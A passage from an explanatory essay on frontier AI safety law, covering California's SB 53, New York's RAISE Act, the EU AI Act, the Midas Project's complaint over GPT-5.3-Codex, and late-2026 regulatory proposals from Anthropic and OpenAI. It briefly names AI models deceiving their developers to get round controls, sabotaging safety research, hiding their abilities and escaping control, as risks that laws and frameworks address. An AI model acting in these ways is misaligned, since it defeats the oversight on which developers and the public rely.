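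The draft bill would also have overridden some state laws. Cimino said that Anthropic wanted any such provision to be narrow, and would revise the draft to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. thezvi still found it unacceptable because the federal standard offered in return was not strong. Overriding state laws could also slow revision. New York took about nine months to pass and sign its law, so states can sometimes fill a gap left by Congress. If Congress set a threshold, barred states from setting their own and gave no agency the power to update it, any change would have to wait for Congress to act again.

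## What changes when the law enforces a company's own policy?

California's SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large AI developer to break its own responsible scaling policy, but it lets the developer decide what to promise in it. New York has adopted the same design, while the European Union also judges whether the policy is good enough.

### How California's law works

The law, whose enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

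1. publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally;
2. follow that framework;
3. publish a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played;
4. send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
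5. report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
6. review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

Only California's Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing the developer. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation even if nobody is harmed.

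The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the developer has followed its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a developer that skips a safeguard because it honestly misread its framework has still broken the law.

SB 53 does little to stop a developer from loosening its framework just before a release. The developer has 30 days to publish the change and a justification for it, so the public could learn of the change after the model is on sale. The justification must be honest, since a misleading one would count as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, but nobody has to approve it.

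The law does set one definition that companies cannot edit, that of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The harm required is far below the COVID-sized catastrophe in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

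The definition also limits arguments about marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). Under this definition, a rival's careless release therefore doesn't make a developer's own model less risky. But a developer may still write a competitor clause into its framework, and the state would then enforce the framework, including that clause.

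The duty to report incidents is narrower, which leaves a serious gap. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on whether its agents' conduct fitted that category.

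SB 53 does not provide for routine state inspections, so it relies heavily on employees to report problems. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents may report dangers and violations to the Attorney General, and the developer must not retaliate. If such an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to their punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Anthropic's internal channel lets staff take a complaint as far as the board, and the law adds an official outside the company who can bring a case.

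### How the other laws differ

With the amendments the governor required, New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. The EU's AI Act differs more because it imposes its own duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice offers a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties.

| Law | Who writes the thresholds? | Who checks? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
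| California's SB 53 | The developer | The Attorney General, usually after the event | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the state's attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, following criteria in the Code | The European Commission's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

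A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU Code must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain which it considers acceptable. OpenAI signed the Code, so it must assess manipulation in Europe, even though it had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code appeared.

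Under the EU AI Act, a developer still chooses its own thresholds, but the European Commission can reject them. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a company that follows a weak framework may still fail to do that. California could punish the same company only if it broke its framework or misled the public. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, which may worry a developer more than a fine. A developer that refuses to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did, must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

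Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a draft of California's SB 53 required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would exist by then. The enacted law dropped this requirement. An audit is useful where the framework is specific, because the auditor can check whether a developer ran a named test or had a named control in place. If a framework requires only "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has to judge what that means or accept the company's view.

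Late amendments weakened California's bill in other ways before it passed. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept assessments of internal use out of public view.

#### How large are the fines?

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the law classes as large, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002 per cent, or about 11 minutes of sales. New York's maximum fine for a repeated violation would cost the larger company about half an hour of sales. The EU could fine it $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum.

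SB 53 does not define where one violation ends and the next begins, so a court might count many. If it treated each day without a required safeguard as a separate violation, the fines for 100 days could reach $100 million, which would still be only 0.2 per cent of the larger company's revenue. If a developer were found to have broken the law, losing government contracts or customers might cost it much more than the fine. The fine therefore understates the deterrent, but nobody has yet measured that effect.

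#### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. On 30 November 2026 Lotz still described federal pre-emption as a matter of debate in Washington.

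### Are vague words the safest?

If the state enforces only the policy a company writes for itself, the company's lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording, because a vague promise is much harder to break than a specific one.

The strength of this incentive depends on the penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sees a 10 per cent chance of breaking a specific promise and a 50 per cent chance that the state would then sue and win. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the expected fine is $50,000, too little to affect how a large company writes its policy. If the fine were $1.5 billion, the expected cost would be $75 million, and the company would think very carefully before making the promise.

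Raising California's fine by itself could make the frameworks vaguer, because companies can avoid the penalty by promising less. The EU's large fines carry less of this danger because a company with a vague framework still has a duty to reduce risk. A legislature that wants heavier penalties should also set minimum content for the frameworks, such as a numerical risk tolerance or a list of tests.

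The texts offer only limited evidence that enforcement has made policies vaguer. The vague phrases Stelling and colleagues found in company policies predate SB 53, so companies evidently had reasons to avoid firm promises before any state could fine them. Anthropic removed its central safety promise soon after the law took effect, but the public record does not show that the law played a part.

A company might also limit its legal exposure by writing a separate policy to comply with the law. thezvi reports that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in addition to its RSP, and complains that it produced one document for the law and another "for real". If SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow the compliance framework rather than the RSP, the company could break a promise that appears only in the RSP without violating that duty.

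A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. SB 53 covers smaller catastrophes than the RSP does, as well as some cyberattacks, for which the RSP's table has no separate threshold. A company may also be willing to experiment more freely, and to promise more than its lawyers would otherwise allow, in a policy that no state can enforce. But the RSP is the document that recruits, journalists and rival companies have read most closely, and readers might reasonably assume that the law now enforces it.

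SB 53 probably still applies to the RSP in one respect, because its ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer tells the public, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report to have a safeguard that did not exist, it could be liable. A sincere promise that it later withdrew would be much harder to treat as a false statement.

### The first alleged violation

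The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, made within days of the model's release in February 2026, raised the problem of vague wording. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

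OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, it said it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

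The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also presents the new model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", which makes the company's position harder to assess. This description does not settle the dispute, because a user can steer the model while it works, and a long supervised task is different from months of independent operation. But OpenAI had not published a way to distinguish the two before the release.

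Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original text was clear and accused OpenAI of calling it ambiguous to avoid admitting a breach. Even if OpenAI's reading was sincere, outsiders didn't see the clarification until the model was already available. If a developer may resolve each ambiguity in its own favour when it releases a model, the duty to follow its framework constrains it much less.

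Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for developers' frameworks, although courts must interpret the law itself liberally. A short amendment applying the contract rule to frameworks would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

The public does not know whether the state investigated. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit or fine over the release is publicly known. The Midas Project cannot sue, because only the Attorney General may seek the penalty in court.

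European enforcement is newer, dating from August 2026, when the Commission became able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. These requests can reveal problems that do not appear in a published framework. No fine against such a developer was publicly known by early December, though four months is short for a European investigation.

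### Did voluntary policies lead to regulation or delay it?

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had founded the organisation from which METR emerged, defended the policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought that even very good policies would not remove the danger and that regulation was necessary. But he expected voluntary policies to make regulation easier, since companies would work out the details and show that the measures were practical.

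Critics replied that companies would point to their own policies as a reason to delay legislation, and that when legislators did act, they would adopt a standard that suited the companies.

Christiano's side can cite the text of SB 53. In its findings, the legislature credits the major developers with having already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but argues that reporting must become compulsory because not all of them report enough to protect the public. The legislature built on the voluntary policies and treated their shortcomings as a reason to act, roughly as Christiano had predicted.

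The strongest evidence for the critics is that California and New York both gave up stricter rules. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act had a similar ban when New York's legislature first passed it, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Both states ended up with laws that rely on the developer's own framework and have much lower fines.

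Voluntary policies gave lawmakers a ready-made alternative that companies could accept, so they probably made it more likely that California would pass some law but less likely that the law would be strong. This history does not prove that the policies caused the retreat. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their uses are. Without the policies, California might have passed a stronger law in 2025, or none at all.

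SB 53 sets hardly any safety levels itself, so the critics' warning that the law would fix safety at too low a level is only partly right. It requires developers to have thresholds but lets them decide where to set them and when to change them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Even so, the law adds penalties for not having a framework or for falsely claiming compliance.

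The leading companies later asked for more regulation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had until then mostly backed transparency laws, because Amodei thought the risks were too unclear for precise rules. He now wanted compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, citing the company's experience with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

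OpenAI followed in September. Its requests to Congress included independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

These requests fit Christiano's view that companies with policies would come to support law, but they came almost three years after the first policy. Anthropic's defence of that delay is reasonable for detailed thresholds, since early ones often turned out badly. It is less convincing for outside audits or a duty to report incidents, because legislators can require both without knowing exactly at what point a model becomes dangerous.

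### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits that a company could not rewrite at will. Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve its successors, and pacing frontier AI development.

Under the first principle, a company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. The assessment would have to cover alignment, monitoring and security. California's law already requires summaries of risks from internal use, but the developer largely decides when to send them. The compulsory outside testing that Amodei wants would be in addition to the company's own assessment.

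The speed limit would legally require a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The rule would not stop the company from selling the model during the wait. That makes the rule cheaper but harder to enforce, because a customer might also use the model for AI research.

The pacing principle most resembles a responsible scaling policy. Under it, the government could block the training or use of a model that had passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is an if-then commitment enforced from outside the company. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so the proposal fits the reason the company gave for withdrawing a similar promise in February.

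Amodei wants a well-defined process for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. He would also let states set stricter rules in most areas and keep existing liability for harm, so a company that followed the law could still have to pay damages if it failed to take reasonable care. That would remove one temptation for companies that write their own rules, which is to use compliance with the legal minimum as a defence against injury claims.

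Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a less detailed proposal a few hours later. Their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the principles that these limits should change as people gain confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grow, and that developers should have to demonstrate that sufficient safeguards are in place before AI progresses past each successive capability threshold.

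OpenAI says it wants shared standards so that a cautious company does not fall behind a careless one, which is the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own promise. It also concedes that applying the standards will involve some judgement. Amodei's outline gives the government a role in that judgement, while OpenAI's two principles leave open who would set the limits or decide that safeguards were sufficient, though Altman acknowledged that "the details will matter a lot".

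### Objections to the proposals

Some critics think the proposals are much too weak. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports Amodei's first three principles and the power to block models. But his group's model suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone fully automated AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

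Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Given the state of risk assessment, he thinks disputes over whether a model is safe enough will be unavoidable. METR's wide range for the pace of progress at Anthropic shows how hard such a dispute could be to settle. A regulator could measure computing power more easily than safety, although a cap would also slow harmless research.

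Compulsory risk assessments may also be easy to satisfy on paper. thezvi supports them but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company could not evade. The embedded evaluators could help by comparing a report with what they see inside the company. Others want a ban instead of risk management. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to prohibit AI too powerful for people to control.

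The opposite complaint is regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, formerly the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. In August 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), he attacked an earlier plan for a federal testing body as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices known for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval and that China would win.

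Sacks has a point about fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If testing and reporting cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 0.04 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion but 4 per cent for one that takes in $500 million. Legislators can reduce this burden by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 largely does. They could also set deadlines for the testing body, but allowing a company to release a dangerous model because the body missed its deadline would defeat the purpose of testing.

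The criticism that industry can capture a regulator applies at least as well to existing laws. Under SB 53, companies write the rules they must follow and can change them at will. An agency that sets the thresholds may come under the industry's influence, but it has to persuade someone else before it can loosen them.

President Trump has also cited competition with China to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In response, Amodei wants to slow China as well by stopping shipments of AI chips and chip-making equipment, ending remote access from China to data centres, and protecting model weights and research secrets more strictly. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that legislators were negotiating three export bills he supports, which could be added to a defence bill that must pass before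 the end of 2026.

The prospects for the safety rules themselves are less certain. According to The Business Times, large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and public concern had made legislation more likely. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside his own company.

The strength of the argument about China depends on how long the American lead is and how long the delay would be. If Lifland is right that the waiting period would delay progress towards automated research by about two months, it would endanger the American lead only if that lead is very short. But he believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than any lead the United States has, so he wants an agreement with China to slow down together. He would pause AI research immediately to allow time to negotiate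 it.
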